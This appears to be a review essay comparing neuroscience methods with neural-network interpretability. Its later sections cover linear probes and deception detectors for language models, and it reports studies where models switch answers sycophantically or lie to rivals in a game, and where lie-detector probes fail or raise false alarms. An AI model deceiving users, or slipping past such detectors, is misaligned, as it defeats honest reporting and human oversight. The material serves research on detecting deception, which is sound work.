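Here θ is the angle of the line, θ₀ is the angle the cell prefers, r₀ is its baseline rate, A is the height of the peak above baseline, and σ is the width. Suppose r₀ is 2 spikes per second, A is 40 and σ is 20 degrees. The cell then fires at 42 spikes per second when the line is at its preferred angle, at about 26 when the line is 20 degrees off, and barely above baseline when it is 60 degrees off. The tests of InceptionV1's curve detectors with drawn curves followed the same procedure.

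Hubel and Wiesel also proposed a circuit in which a cell could detect a line by adding up signals from earlier cells whose preferred spots lay in a row. A cell that tolerated small shifts in the line's position could add up signals from several of these line detectors. *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems* (Klindt, Sanborn and colleagues, 2023) describes how this grew into the standard model of vision, in which each stage combines simpler features until single neurons represent whole objects, such as a friend's face.

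*Artificial neural networks for neuroscientists* (Yang and Wang, 2020) points out that the same findings influenced the design of convolutional networks. InceptionV1 is a convolutional network, so its early layers may resemble V1 partly because its designers built on earlier networks modelled on the visual system. The resemblance is therefore weak evidence that neuroscience's methods will also work on its deeper layers.

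### How much of V1 the tuning curves explained

Neuroscientists had the most success with V1, but Bruno Olshausen and David Field argued in a 2005 review, *How Close Are We to Understanding V1?*, that the field understood only 10 to 20 percent of how V1 works under normal conditions.

Part of their argument was that researchers had studied an unrepresentative sample of neurons. Electrodes pick up large, active cells more easily than small, quiet ones, and experimenters tended to keep the cells that responded well to their stimuli. Those stimuli were mostly bars, spots and gratings, and models based on them predicted only part of a cell's response to natural scenes. A cell's response also depends on what surrounds the small patch of the scene that drives it, and a tuning curve measured with an isolated bar doesn't capture this effect.

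These shortfalls compound. If researchers have characterised 40% of the neurons in an area, and their models explain 35% of the variation in those neurons' responses to natural scenes, they can account for only about 14% of the area's activity. *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (Jonas and Kording, 2017) also mentions the great diversity of cells found side by side in V1.

Researchers working on InceptionV1 can look at every neuron, which avoids the sampling problem, but they still face a version of the stimulus problem. Even their best-studied curve detector was much harder to explain on ordinary photographs than on drawn curves. If V1 is the standard for a solved case, then "solved" means that a simple description captures a real preference, though much of the activity on natural input may still be unexplained.

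### Mixed selectivity in prefrontal cortex

Tuning curves were harder to use in prefrontal cortex, an association area behind the forehead involved in planning and following rules. Neurons there often respond to several task variables at once, in combinations that differ from cell to cell. Many researchers concentrated on the cells with clear preferences, but in *The importance of mixed selectivity in complex cognitive tasks*, Rigotti, Barak and colleagues (2013) asked what function the cells with mixed responses might serve.

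The analysis used recordings from monkeys that had to remember two pictures and the order in which they appeared. In one version of the task, the monkeys later judged whether a second sequence matched the first. In the other, they looked at the two remembered pictures in the right order. The 12 possible sequences and two versions made 24 conditions.

A neuron has linear mixed selectivity if its response is a sum of separate effects, such as one for the picture and one for the task. It has nonlinear mixed selectivity if the effect of one variable depends on another, for example if the neuron fires for a certain picture only during recall. *New insights on single-neuron selectivity in the era of population-level approaches*, a 2022 review, attributes the computational advantages of mixed selectivity to the nonlinear kind.

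For example, suppose a monkey sees picture A or picture B, and should look left for B under rule 1 and for A under rule 2. Let x be 1 for picture B and 0 for A, and let y be 1 for rule 2 and 0 for rule 1. The monkey should look left when exactly one of x and y is 1, a function called exclusive or (XOR).

| Condition | x | y | xy | x + y − 2xy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Picture A, rule 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
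| Picture B, rule 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Picture A, rule 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Picture B, rule 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Suppose the brain has one neuron for x and one for y, and a later neuron signals "left" when w₁x + w₂y is greater than a threshold t. The later neuron must not fire for picture A under rule 1, so t can't be negative. It must fire for picture B under rule 1 and for picture A under rule 2, so w₁ and w₂ must each exceed t. But then w₁ + w₂ also exceeds t, so any weights that meet these conditions make the neuron wrongly signal "left" for picture B under rule 2. Adding a neuron that computes xy solves the problem, because x + y − 2xy is 1 in the two "left" conditions and 0 in the others.

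The neuron that makes this possible is hard to label because it fires only for picture B under rule 2. An experimenter who averages over the rules will find that it responds more to picture B, and one who averages over the pictures will find that it responds more under rule 2, but each description is incomplete. A neuron that computes XOR itself is even harder to label, because its average response is ½ for either picture and ½ for either rule. Its single-variable tuning curves are flat, so a researcher who relied on them might discard it as irrelevant even though it encodes the answer.

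Rigotti and colleagues tested whether such neurons also carry information about single variables. They adjusted the recorded responses so that no neuron's average firing depended on a given variable, then trained a linear decoder on the whole population. The decoder could still recover the variable.

Even if every neuron has the same average activity in both versions of the task, a threshold on a weighted sum of the neurons can separate most of the 24 conditions by task. It can't separate all of them, because the weighted sum also has the same average in both versions. For example, the sum could be +1 for eleven of the recall sequences and −11 for the twelfth, with the signs reversed for recognition. Both averages are zero, but the sign of the sum identifies the task in 22 of the 24 conditions.

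They also measured the dimensionality of the activity, the number of independent directions the 24 average patterns spanned. With more directions, a later neuron can divide up the conditions in more ways. Dimensionality was high when the monkeys answered correctly and fell sharply when they made mistakes. This suggests that the mixing helps, although a lapse in attention could have caused both the mistakes and the drop.

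Researchers disagree about how common nonlinear mixing is. *More Prominent Nonlinear Mixed Selectivity in the Dorsolateral Prefrontal than Posterior Parietal Cortex* (2022) found only limited amounts in either area. Mixing can also arise without learning. *Reservoir Computing Properties of Neural Dynamics in Prefrontal Cortex* (2016) simulated networks with fixed random connections, and 99.9% of the 1,000 units showed nonlinear mixing. However, *Hebbian-inspired rewiring of a random network replicates pattern of selectivity* (Lindsay, Rigotti and colleagues, 2014) found that random connections only partly explain the prefrontal recordings. Mixed responses alone are therefore poor evidence that a brain or a network has learned something useful.

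Sparse autoencoders are meant to separate mixed responses, but the example shows they may not recover the variables a researcher has in mind. The three neurons for x, y and xy give the pattern (1, 1, 1) for picture B under rule 2. A dictionary with one direction per neuron needs three active latents to rebuild this pattern, while a dictionary with a latent for "picture B under rule 2" needs only one, so the sparsity penalty favours the second dictionary. That latent would be accurate, but the dictionary would have no single latent for picture B or for rule 2.

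### Silencing areas that track a decision

Neurons can also track an abstract variable closely without the animal depending on them. Katz, Yates and colleagues tested this in two areas of the monkey brain in *Dissociated functional significance of decision-related activity in the primate dorsal stream* (2016). The middle temporal area (MT) responds to visual motion. Neurons in the lateral intraparietal area (LIP), part of association cortex, fire progressively more or less as evidence accumulates, which made LIP the textbook example of a decision in progress.

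The monkeys watched a moving pattern and looked at one of two targets to report its direction. The researchers measured each neuron's choice probability, which is how well its firing predicts the animal's choice when the stimulus is the same. Chance is 0.5. MT neurons averaged 0.54 and LIP neurons averaged 0.70, so LIP predicted the monkeys' decisions better by this measure.

The researchers then injected muscimol, a drug that silences neurons, and used electrodes to check that it had worked. Silencing MT reduced the monkeys' sensitivity to motion by 68.5%. Performance recovered when the researchers moved the pattern outside the affected part of the visual field, so the drug had not just made the animals drowsy. Silencing LIP in 21 sessions reduced sensitivity by 3.7%, which was not statistically significant, and produced no clear bias towards either target. But when the monkeys could freely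 choose between two targets in another task, silencing LIP made them choose the one on the affected side less often.

This became a popular and sound warning against inferring function from correlation. Katz and colleagues cautioned, however, that the null result might arise because other areas do the same work in parallel. They had also placed a choice target, rather than the motion, in the affected part of the visual field, and nobody had yet tested the reverse arrangement.

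In *Posterior parietal cortex plays a causal role in perceptual and categorical decisions*, Yang Zhou and David Freedman (2019) report that silencing LIP impaired monkeys' decisions, more so when the visual pattern was in the affected part of the visual field than when the response targets were. *Area of brain associated with spatial awareness and planning actions*, an account from UChicago Medicine, part of the researchers' own university, says that the 2016 study had tested only LIP's role in planning movements, whereas the new results point to a role in making sense of images.

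Jeurissen, Shushruth and colleagues (2022), in *Deficits in decision-making induced by parietal cortex inactivation are compensated*, found another reason for the earlier null result, which is that other parts of the brain apparently take over when parietal neurons are silenced. They silenced about one and a half times as much tissue as the previous studies and followed the monkeys trial by trial. In the first 100 trials, all four animals chose the target on the affected side less often than before. This bias faded and was almost gone by trial 500, although the neurons were still silent. In the three monkeys that received muscimol, the bias was also weaker in later sessions.

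The main effect was a bias against one side, and the effect on sensitivity was inconsistent. The finding is therefore better evidence that LIP influences decisions than that it weighs the evidence. Jeurissen and colleagues concluded more generally that "causation does not imply necessity", meaning that an area can contribute to a decision even if the animal can decide without that area.

The same caution applies only partly to ablation in artificial networks. A network's weights stay fixed while a researcher tests it, so it can't learn to compensate over several hundred trials. But it may already have a second route to the answer, like the direct link from Dallas to "Austin" in Claude 3.5 Haiku. If removing a feature changes nothing, the model may not use that feature, or it may have another route.

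### Neurons and directions with simple descriptions

Association areas also contain neurons that are surprisingly easy to describe. Rodrigo Quian Quiroga and colleagues (2005) recorded from the medial temporal lobe, a region important for memory, in epilepsy patients who had electrodes implanted for medical reasons. One neuron responded to many different photographs of the actress Jennifer Aniston. Another responded to photographs of Halle Berry, a drawing of her and her written name. The written name looks almost nothing like the photographs, so the neuron was selective for the person.

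These "concept cells" are strong evidence against the idea that abstraction always makes single neurons unreadable. But the researchers could show each patient only about a hundred pictures at a time, so a neuron that responds to one of them might also respond to dozens of people and places the patient was never shown. The evidence that a neuron responds to Halle Berry is therefore much stronger than the evidence that it responds only to her.

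Junya Hirokawa and colleagues (2019) challenged the idea that frontal neurons mix variables at random. They trained rats to make decisions based on smell and expected reward, then grouped neurons in the orbitofrontal cortex by their responses, without defining the groups in advance. The neurons fell into distinct groups, and each group's responses matched one variable in a model of the rats' choices, such as how confident the rat should be. Neurons that sent signals to the striatum, a deeper structure, also mostly carried a single variable, which makes the match less likely to be an accident of the grouping method.

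Pure and mixed neurons can coexist. *Sequential neuronal processing of number values, abstract decision, and action* (2024) found that when monkeys compared numbers, some prefrontal neurons responded only to number, others only to the decision "same" or "different", and many to combinations. The population's code for the decision also worked for number pairs that had not been used to find it.

Silvia Bernardi and colleagues (2020) made this kind of generalisation their main test. Their monkeys learned the correct response to each of four pictures. From time to time the correct responses switched without warning, so the animals had to keep track of which of two contexts they were in. No picture or sound signalled the context. The context was an abstract variable in the sense used here, but the experimenters knew its value on every trial because they controlled it.

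Bernardi and colleagues trained a decoder to tell the contexts apart using some conditions, then tested it on conditions left out of training. He, Achterberg and colleagues (2024), in a review of what interpretability research can learn from neuroscience, explain that success on the new conditions implies that a variable is encoded along roughly the same direction whatever values the other variables take. Bernardi and colleagues found this geometry for several task variables in the hippocampus and prefrontal cortex.

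Decoding a variable accurately in familiar conditions doesn't imply this geometry. Suppose four neurons each fire for one of the four combinations of picture and rule in the earlier example. A linear decoder trained on all four combinations can read out the picture, the rule or their XOR perfectly. But a decoder that learns to recognise picture B under rule 1 fails under rule 2, because the two neurons it relies on are silent.

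This also shows how Bernardi's results can fit with Rigotti's. If neurons mostly add up separate effects, with only a small interaction between them, a readout trained under one rule still works under the other. The small interaction also makes XOR readable, as long as noise doesn't obscure it. A probe can therefore generalise even when the code contains many neurons with no simple label.

Klindt and colleagues looked for readable directions in inferior temporal (IT) cortex, a late stage of the visual system that helps recognise objects. They used existing recordings of responses to 1,379 images at 449 sites. They applied K-means clustering to group images that produced similar patterns of activity, and took each group's average pattern as a direction. The images that most activated a direction had more in common than those that most activated a single neuron. Some directions corresponded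 to faces, and others to keyboard keys, round objects or written characters.

The same advantage appeared in 159 neurons from an area specialised for faces, where earlier researchers had argued that individual neurons encode interpretable features. Directions can therefore be clearer even where single neurons have a meaning. In brain scans of people looking at photographs, the directions also carried over from one person to another better than individual measurements did.

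The way Klindt and colleagues scored interpretability weakens this evidence. They replaced human participants with an automatic measure of image similarity, and checked it against the human judgments that Zimmermann and colleagues had collected for an artificial network. The agreement was reasonable only for that network's early layers, so they restricted their detailed analysis of artificial networks to an early layer. But they also used the measure on IT cortex, a late stage, so this example of a successful method in deep representations depends on a measure checked near the input. A separate score based on image categories supported the same conclusion in the first set of recordings.

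### A known machine

Nobody has a full account of how the brain works that could be used to check the conclusions of these experiments. So Jonas and Kording tried neuroscience's methods on a machine that engineers understand completely, the MOS 6502, a microprocessor used in the Apple I and early Atari consoles. They simulated all 3,510 of its transistors while it started up the video games *Donkey Kong*, *Space Invaders* and *Pitfall*.

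They removed each transistor in turn and checked whether the three games still started. Removing any of 1,560 transistors stopped all three games, and removing any of 1,565 others had no effect. Some transistors were needed for just one game. These transistors carry out simple operations, such as adding binary digits, that one game happened to need and the others didn't, so calling one a "Donkey Kong transistor" would be misleading.

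Tuning curves were no more reliable. Jonas and Kording plotted how often transistors switched on against the brightness of the most recent pixel on the screen. A few transistors had strong, clean tuning, much like neurons in sensory cortex. But they knew from the chip's design that these transistors had no direct connection to the pixel's brightness. The tuning probably reflected differences between stages of the game.

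They also reduced the activity of the whole chip to six underlying signals and compared these with 25 signals whose purpose they knew. Some of the six matched the chip's clock, and one matched the signal for switching between reading and writing memory. The method had found real variables, but it revealed almost nothing about how the chip processes information. Researchers who didn't already know how the chip worked would still have counted this as a success.

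Defenders of the methods can object that a chip is a poor stand-in for a brain, because its designers reused the same few kinds of part everywhere and it has little of a brain's redundancy. Jonas and Kording agree that people should be careful about generalising. They also admit that the games were a bad choice of behaviour for a lesion study, since each one uses many operations at once, and that making the chip repeat a single calculation could have given clearer results. The study shows that the methods can produce convincing results about a machine while missing how it works, and that only someone who already knew would notice, but it doesn't prove that the methods fail on brains.

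### Where the comparison with artificial networks breaks down

Artificial networks are much easier to study than brains. Researchers can record every unit, read every weight exactly, and rerun the same input as often as they like with one thing changed. They can also examine an untrained copy of the network, which no neuroscientist can do with an adult brain. Klindt and colleagues examined untrained networks and found that clusters were already more interpretable than single neurons, so part of the advantage they found in trained networks may not come from training.

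This access removes some causes of neuroscience's difficulties, such as biased samples of neurons and drugs that spread unevenly through tissue, but not all of them. Jonas and Kording had the same complete access to their microprocessor and still learned little. He and colleagues note that a full map of the neurons and connections of the tiny worm *C. elegans* was not enough to explain its behaviour.

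Neuroscientists often had a list of the variables, which interpretability researchers often lack. The monkeys in Rigotti's recordings had to keep track of two pictures and a task, and the experimenters had chosen all three. Bernardi's researchers also knew the contexts in their experiment, though the animals couldn't see them. Nobody wrote such a list for a language model. He et al. add that engineers usually train a network because they don't have an algorithm for the task, so they can't know which algorithm to look for inside it. Simple arithmetic is an exception, since mathematicians know what a solution looks like.

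Testing only a few variables can also make neurons look simpler than they are. In a task with four variables, a neuron that seems to encode only confidence might depend on a fifth that the experiment never changed. A researcher who tests a language model's latent on a narrow set of prompts could make the same mistake, because these models take in text about almost anything.

Mixed responses are less of an obstacle when researchers know the variables. In *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest*, Saha, Bergen and Khosla (2026) borrowed a test from neurology called double dissociation and applied it to directions in a network's activity as well as to its units. If damage to one part impairs only function A, and damage to another impairs only function B, the two functions depend on separable mechanisms.

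Saha and colleagues began with small recurrent networks, which process their input step by step, trained on 11 tasks like those used with monkeys. One comparison was between a task of responding in the opposite direction to a stimulus and a task of judging which of two stimuli was stronger. Some of the networks used the tanh activation function, and earlier researchers had found no separate groups of units for different tasks in such networks. Saha and colleagues gave each network a score for double dissociation. Removing units chosen for each task gave a score of 0.00, and a better search over units raised it only to 0.08. Removing groups of directions gave 0.37 when the directions had to be at right angles, and 0.47 when they didn't.

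Saha and colleagues found a similar pattern in larger models. In one image model, the content of a picture and its artistic style were almost inseparable by unit but separated well by direction. In language models, grammar and meaning also separated better by direction than by unit, throughout the layers. This evidence is weaker because they didn't remove anything from these models. They tested whether the nearest neighbours of an image or sentence, measured along the chosen directions, shared its content, style, grammar or meaning.

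This is encouraging for methods that look for directions, and it suggests that neuroscience's trouble with single neurons is a poor reason to give up on middle layers. But Saha and colleagues told their method what to separate by training it on pairs, such as the same scene in two styles or two sentences with the same grammar and different words. Their results show that a known distinction can have its own directions even when no unit is dedicated to it, but not that a researcher could discover an unknown distinction in the same way.

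Deception is a hard case for both neuroscience and interpretability. He et al. report that parts of the human prefrontal cortex become more active when people deceive, and that neuroscientists still debate whether this activity causes the deception or only accompanies it.

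## Does a probe read the abstract concept or a surface cue?

A deception probe for a language model may score well because it detects the abstract concept of deception or a simpler cue that accompanied deception in the examples. It can be unclear which, as with brain activity during deception.

### How a linear probe works

Researchers train a linear probe on examples with known labels, such as true and false statements. They run each example through the network and record the activation vector h at one layer. The probe then computes

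p = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w · h + b))),

where p is the estimated probability that the statement is true. Training adjusts the vector w and the number b until p is close to 1 for true statements and close to 0 for false ones, while the network's own weights stay fixed. Because w is a direction in the layer's activation space, researchers often treat it as the direction of the feature itself.

They then test the probe on new examples. Some report accuracy, and others report AUROC, the same measure as the AUC in Kopf and colleagues' test of neuron descriptions. Here, AUROC is the chance that the probe scores a true statement above a false one, so a value near 0 means the probe ranks almost every pair in the wrong order.

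Testing a probe on new examples can show whether it has only memorised its training data. Memorisation is a real risk because an activation vector in Llama 3.3 70B has 8,192 numbers, enough for a linear probe to fit several thousand examples perfectly even if their labels are random. But this test can't detect reliance on a surface cue present in both the training and test data. *Beyond Fixed Directions* (2026) looked for a direction that separates reasoning tasks from memory tasks. It first compared maths problems with trivia questions, but prompt length alone was highly predictive of the task type. On a more controlled set of tasks, a single direction still reached 99.75% accuracy, though differences in vocabulary could explain part of that.

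### Random labels for words

Hewitt and Liang (2019) showed how to measure the effect of one surface cue, the identity of the word, in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*. They trained probes to tag each word with one of 45 parts of speech. Many words nearly always take the same tag, so a probe that can recognise the word "dog" can memorise that its tag is "noun", regardless of what grammatical information the model represents.

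Their control task gives every word in the vocabulary a random tag and keeps that tag wherever the word appears. "Dog" might count as a past-tense verb in every sentence. Grammar is no help here, so a probe can succeed only by recognising the word and memorising its tag. The measure they built on this is

selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task.

They probed ELMo, a 2018 language model that starts from the spelling of each word and adds context in two further layers. On the first of these layers, a linear probe tagged 97.2% of words correctly and scored 71.2% on the control task, a selectivity of 26.0. A probe with a hidden layer of 1,000 units scored 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of 4.5. The extra capacity improved tagging by 0.1 points but made memorising far easier. Shrinking the hidden layer to ten units raised selectivity to 16.6 and barely reduced accuracy.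 Dropout, the usual remedy, which randomly switches off parts of the probe during training, did not reliably raise selectivity.

Earlier researchers had found that ELMo's first layer was slightly better for tagging than its second. Hewitt and Liang compared the two layers, along with a version of ELMo whose context layers were untrained.

| Layer | Linear probe: accuracy | Linear probe: control | Linear probe: selectivity | Hidden-layer probe: accuracy | Hidden-layer probe: selectivity |
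| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Untrained | 96.3 | 75.7 | 20.6 | 97.1 | 1.6 |
| First | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 | 97.3 | 4.5 |
| Second | 96.6 | 65.2 | 31.4 | 97.0 | 8.8 |

Probes were slightly more accurate on the first layer than on the second, where accuracy was hardly better than on an untrained layer. In the control task, random tags were harder to learn from the second layer than from the first, so word identity is harder to recover there. Hewitt and Liang proposed that probes on the first layer did slightly better because they could use word identity, while probes on the second had to rely more on information the model had computed from context.

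Selectivity shows that the cue was easier to reach in the first layer, but it does not quite prove that the probe relied on it. The results were also less consistent for a second task, finding each word's grammatical parent. The simplest probe on this task had a selectivity of 6.7 on the first layer and 6.2 on the second, although Hewitt and Liang describe the second layer as more selective across all their probes.

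Even so, the comparison matters to anyone judging a method by its results near the input. The layer nearer the input looked better at least partly because a confounding surface cue was strongest there. Lower accuracy in deeper layers may mean only that this cue has faded, and a high score near the input may be weaker evidence for the method than it seems.

### Controls for other cues

Random word labels help only when word identity is the likely cue. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) reports negative selectivity for a word's distance from its grammatical parent and its depth in the sentence's structure, both of which depend mostly on context. Negative selectivity means that the random labels were easier to decode than the real ones. Selectivity for both properties still rose steadily as the language model trained, so the negative values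 don't mean that the model had learned nothing about them.

Researchers can sometimes remove the cue instead of measuring it. *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026), a study of how models count characters, trains and tests its probes on different words, so memorising the training words doesn't help a probe on the test words. The paper argues that this makes a control task unnecessary.

Researchers can also control for another cue if they know what it is. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) used probes to predict which internal states from a chain of reasoning would lead a model to the right answer when patched in. States from early in the chain worked more often, so a probe could do well by reading a state's position. The control therefore shuffled the real labels among states at the same position. All 50 probes outperformed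 this control, by an average of 0.284 AUROC in one model and 0.263 in the other.

### Whether the model uses the information

A probe can also find a property that the model doesn't depend on. Similarly, in some experiments, neurons in the lateral intraparietal area (LIP) predicted monkeys' choices, but silencing them barely affected performance.

Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, tested for this by erasing a property and checking what the model could no longer do. They erased grammatical properties from the vectors that the language model BERT uses to predict words. For a single direction w, erasing means replacing each activation vector h with

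h − (w · h / ‖w‖²) w,

which leaves nothing along w. One round is rarely enough, because a new probe may find the same information along another direction. *Refit the Probe* (2026) argues for this reason that removing one direction doesn't test whether a model needs the information. Elazar and colleagues kept training new probes and removing their directions until no linear probe could beat the strategy of always guessing the most common label.

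Removing many directions damages a model regardless of what they represent, so the researchers also removed the same number of random directions. Before any removal, BERT predicted about 94% of words correctly, which is high because it could see the words it was predicting.

| Property | Probe accuracy | Directions removed | Word prediction after erasing it | Word prediction after random removal |
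| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Grammatical relation | 76.0 | 738 | 7.1 | 12.3 |
| Detailed part of speech | 89.5 | 585 | 12.3 | 56.5 |
| Basic part of speech | 92.3 | 264 | 61.9 | 89.7 |
| Names of people, places etc. | 93.5 | 133 | 83.1 | 92.6 |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1 | 36 | 94.2 | 93.8 |
| End of a phrase | 83.1 | 22 | 94.3 | 93.9 |

Probes found the starts and ends of phrases with 83 to 85% accuracy, compared with about 59% for always guessing the most common label. Yet erasing this information very slightly improved BERT's predictions. Erasing part-of-speech information did far more harm than random removal. Across the six properties tested, probe accuracy had almost no correlation with the damage from erasure (0.085), though six properties are too few to establish much.

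The first row is weaker evidence than Elazar and colleagues suggest. BERT's vectors have 768 dimensions, so removing 738 leaves only 30, and removing 738 at random did nearly as much damage. The phrase result doesn't show that BERT ignores phrases, because BERT might use the information in an earlier layer, as the researchers suggested. When they hid the words BERT had to predict, as in its training, erasing phrase boundaries lowered accuracy by about a point, slightly more than random removal did.

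### Convincing scores from shuffled properties

*LLMs Explain't* (Abdelhalim, Edinger and colleagues, 2026) began as a study of how language models represent abstraction and became an analysis of why its methods failed. One method was property inference, which uses a word's vector to predict which properties people associate with the thing it names, such as a dog having fur. Researchers often treat good predictions as evidence that the vector contains this knowledge.

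Abdelhalim and colleagues tested the method on word vectors from BERT's input layer, which carry no context. On one list of 541 concepts, it scored 0.25, where 1 would be an exact match to the properties people gave the concepts. When they assigned properties to concepts at random, keeping the list equally sparse, it still scored 0.10. The same change lowered scores on two other lists from 0.18 to 0.06 and from 0.74 to 0.30. Completely random values scored 0.01 on all three lists.

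The paper describes the shuffled scores as nearly the same as the originals, but they are less than half as high. The gap is smaller when each score is compared with the highest achievable score. When the researchers predicted the first list from itself, that maximum was 0.27 with the real properties and 0.13 with the shuffled ones. So the statistics of the lists explain part of the original scores, and much of the rest may still reflect knowledge in the vectors.

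Another test replaced each concept's correct category, such as "animal" for a dog, with a random one and left all its other properties intact. The score on the first list fell only from 0.25 to 0.23. Abdelhalim and colleagues took this as a sign that the method is insensitive to meaning, but we would expect a small drop if categories make up a small part of the list.

These artefacts appeared in the input layer, so they can affect a method even when it is used close to the input. The researchers also found that by the middle of the network, a token's vector had lost much of its similarity to the original word, because the model mixes in information from other tokens. A probe that reads the vector at one word's position may therefore be picking up information from neighbouring words.

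### Truth across different kinds of statement

Random word labels can't control for the cues that matter in research on truth and deception. Whether a statement is true depends on the whole sentence and on the world, and whether it is a lie also depends on what the speaker believes. The likely cues are features of the situation, such as an instruction to lie or a character with a motive to lie.

In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) tested how well truth probes trained on one kind of truth work on others. They built sets of true and false statements of five kinds: definitions, facts about the world, logical inferences, facts within fiction, and ethical claims. In Llama 3.3 70B, probes trained on any one kind worked well on the other four, which is hard to explain by a cue specific to one topic.

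The same probes almost entirely failed on two kinds of lying, with an AUROC of about 0.55. One was sycophancy. The researchers first asked the model a science question with no other context, then asked it again on behalf of a user who claimed expertise and stated an answer. They counted a switch to the user's answer as a lie and paired it with a case where the model kept its original answer.

The other was an inverted setting with the prompt "Pretend you're a dishonest person making statements about the world". The user expects falsehoods, so the researchers counted true statements as lies, which is debatable. A probe that tracked only whether statements were true would get every case backwards and score 0, so a low score is not clearly a failure. A score near 0.55 suggests the probes did not consistently follow either the truth or the user's expectations.

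Ying and colleagues could predict these failures almost perfectly by comparing the directions of two probes, w_A from the training domain and w_B from the test domain:

similarity = w_Aᵀ Σ w_B / √((w_Aᵀ Σ w_A)(w_Bᵀ Σ w_B))

Here Σ is the covariance of the activations in the test data. The measure explained 98% of the variation in how well probes transferred, compared with 56% for the ordinary angle between the two directions. The close fit is less surprising given that the formula equals the correlation between the two probes' raw scores on the test data. Computing the measure requires a probe trained on the test domain, so researchers can't use it to predict whether a probe will transfer to a kind of lie for which they have no labels.

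Chat training may cause a model to represent sycophancy differently from other falsehoods. Probes trained on four of the five kinds of truth detected sycophancy with an AUROC of 0.74 in the base versions of two Llama models, but 0.62 and 0.59 in the chat versions.

### False alarms on honest text

In *Position* (June 2026), a paper calling for stronger evidence in research on deceptive AI, Gupta, Nutter and colleagues tested whether deception probes can tell lies from honest text that resembles lies. They used two published probes for Llama 3.3 70B, one trained on statements made under instructions to be honest or dishonest, and the other on examples of characters who had a motive to lie. Every new example was honest, in that the model was not trying to fool the user.

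Both probes raised false alarms on 87 to 100% of sarcastic remarks, answers in a game of "wrong answers only", and lines an actor recited in rehearsal. When the model played a medieval peasant with mistaken beliefs, the probe trained on characters raised false alarms 96% of the time, and the other did so only 4% of the time. Both raised false alarms less than 36% of the time when the model paraphrased or translated someone else's lie, or played an alien who had just arrived on Earth.

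Sarcasm and wrong answers contain false statements, so a probe for falsehood could reasonably respond to them. Responding to recited lines is a clearer failure, since the actor deceives no one. Gupta and colleagues concluded that these probes detect role-play, false content or deception as a topic, and can't distinguish lying from reciting lines in a play.

The low rates are harder to interpret. Paraphrases and translations repeat similar lies, so false content alone can't be enough to set off the probes. But the printed examples also include the model's own comments on its work, and the researchers averaged the probe's score over the whole response, which could have diluted the signal. The answer in the printed alien example is correct.

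### When the truth and the expected answer coincide

*The Truth Was Never Gone* isolates one confound in a simple game. A prompt gives the model a secret bit, 0 or 1, which the model should report correctly to an ally and flip for a rival. Suppose researchers train a truth probe only on conversations with allies, where they can expect honesty. In all of those conversations, the true bit is also the answer the game prescribes, so the training labels can't show which of the two the probe has learned. The paper calls this perfect aliasing.

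With rivals, the prescribed answer is always the opposite of the truth. The same probe's two scores must therefore add up to one:

AUROC for the prescribed answer = 1 − AUROC for the truth

In the paper, three copies of Gemma-2-9B were trained with rewards for playing the game, and all three lied to rivals every time. In the final layer, probes trained on conversations with allies had an average AUROC of 0.006 for the truth in conversations with rivals. Probes trained on both kinds of conversation scored 1.000 on the same activations, so the true bit was still there, and the low score doesn't show that the models had learned to hide the truth. The probes trained on both had about twice as many training examples, so the comparison can't show how much of the improvement came from separating the two labels.

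A probe can score perfectly on honest examples and still fail on deceptive ones. *The Truth Was Never Gone* also gave Llama-3.1-8B several versions of the instructions to deceive rivals. For one version, it compared a probe retrained on that version with a probe carried over unchanged from another version. Both were 100% accurate with allies, but with rivals the retrained probe had an AUROC of 0.080 and the unchanged one 0.986.

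Because the prompt states the bit, a probe might only read a copy of the input. In a harder version, the model must infer the bit. For example, the prompt might give the lengths of two queues and a rule that the bit is 1 if the first is shorter. In Gemma-2-9B, a probe trained on both roles could read a stated bit by layer 4. On an inferred bit, it did no better than chance through layer 16 but reached 1.000 by layer 24. A probe trained on two of the four wordings of this task also worked on the other two, with an AUROC of 0.93 to 0.98 from layer 28 onwards.

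This is some of the best evidence that a probe can find something in deeper layers that appears nowhere in the input. The researchers could obtain it because they knew the bit on every trial. The evidence doesn't cover models that lie reliably, since no model in the study lied consistently about an inferred bit.

### Eight lie detectors under stress

*Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, also from September 2026, tested eight existing probes for such confounds. It had three language models answer questions as an ordinary assistant and as one of 15 characters whose beliefs contradict the facts, such as a flat-earther or a medieval physician. The researchers counted an answer as a lie if it contradicted what the ordinary assistant would say.

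In the first test, every true answer followed the assistant's prompt and every false one followed a character's prompt, so a probe could succeed just by recognising the prompt. The second test placed both answers after the character's prompt. Three further tests set the truth against one suspected confound at a time:

- Likelihood: earlier examples in the prompt reward wrong answers, which makes a false answer more probable than a true one.
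- Character's belief: the prompt describes someone who privately believes a falsehood but may or may not say so.
- Compliance: the prompt asks for an answer in square brackets, and only the wrong answer has them.

The results for Llama 3.3 70B include these AUROCs, listed by what each probe learned from:

| Training examples | Separate prompts | Same prompt | Likelihood | Character's belief | Compliance |
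| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| True and false facts, in chat format | 0.899 | 0.885 | 1.000 | 0.791 | 0.105 |
| Instructions to be honest or dishonest | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.399 | 0.747 | 0.170 |
| Characters with a motive to lie | 0.941 | 0.819 | 0.720 | 0.640 | 0.393 |
| Replies to "Did you lie?" | 0.901 | 0.328 | 1.000 | 0.993 | 0.141 |
| True and false replies to one prompt | 0.906 | 0.901 | 0.639 | 1.000 | 0.032 |
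| Simple facts, plus orders to answer wrongly | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

The last row shows a new probe whose training data included questions where the model was told to give the wrong answer, so the true answer was unlikely and went against the instructions. Only one of the older probes scored above chance on compliance, and it had ranked most answers backwards in the first test. The others tended to score the answer that followed the instructions as the true one, much as the probes trained on allies in the secret-bit game ranked the prescribed answer above the true one.

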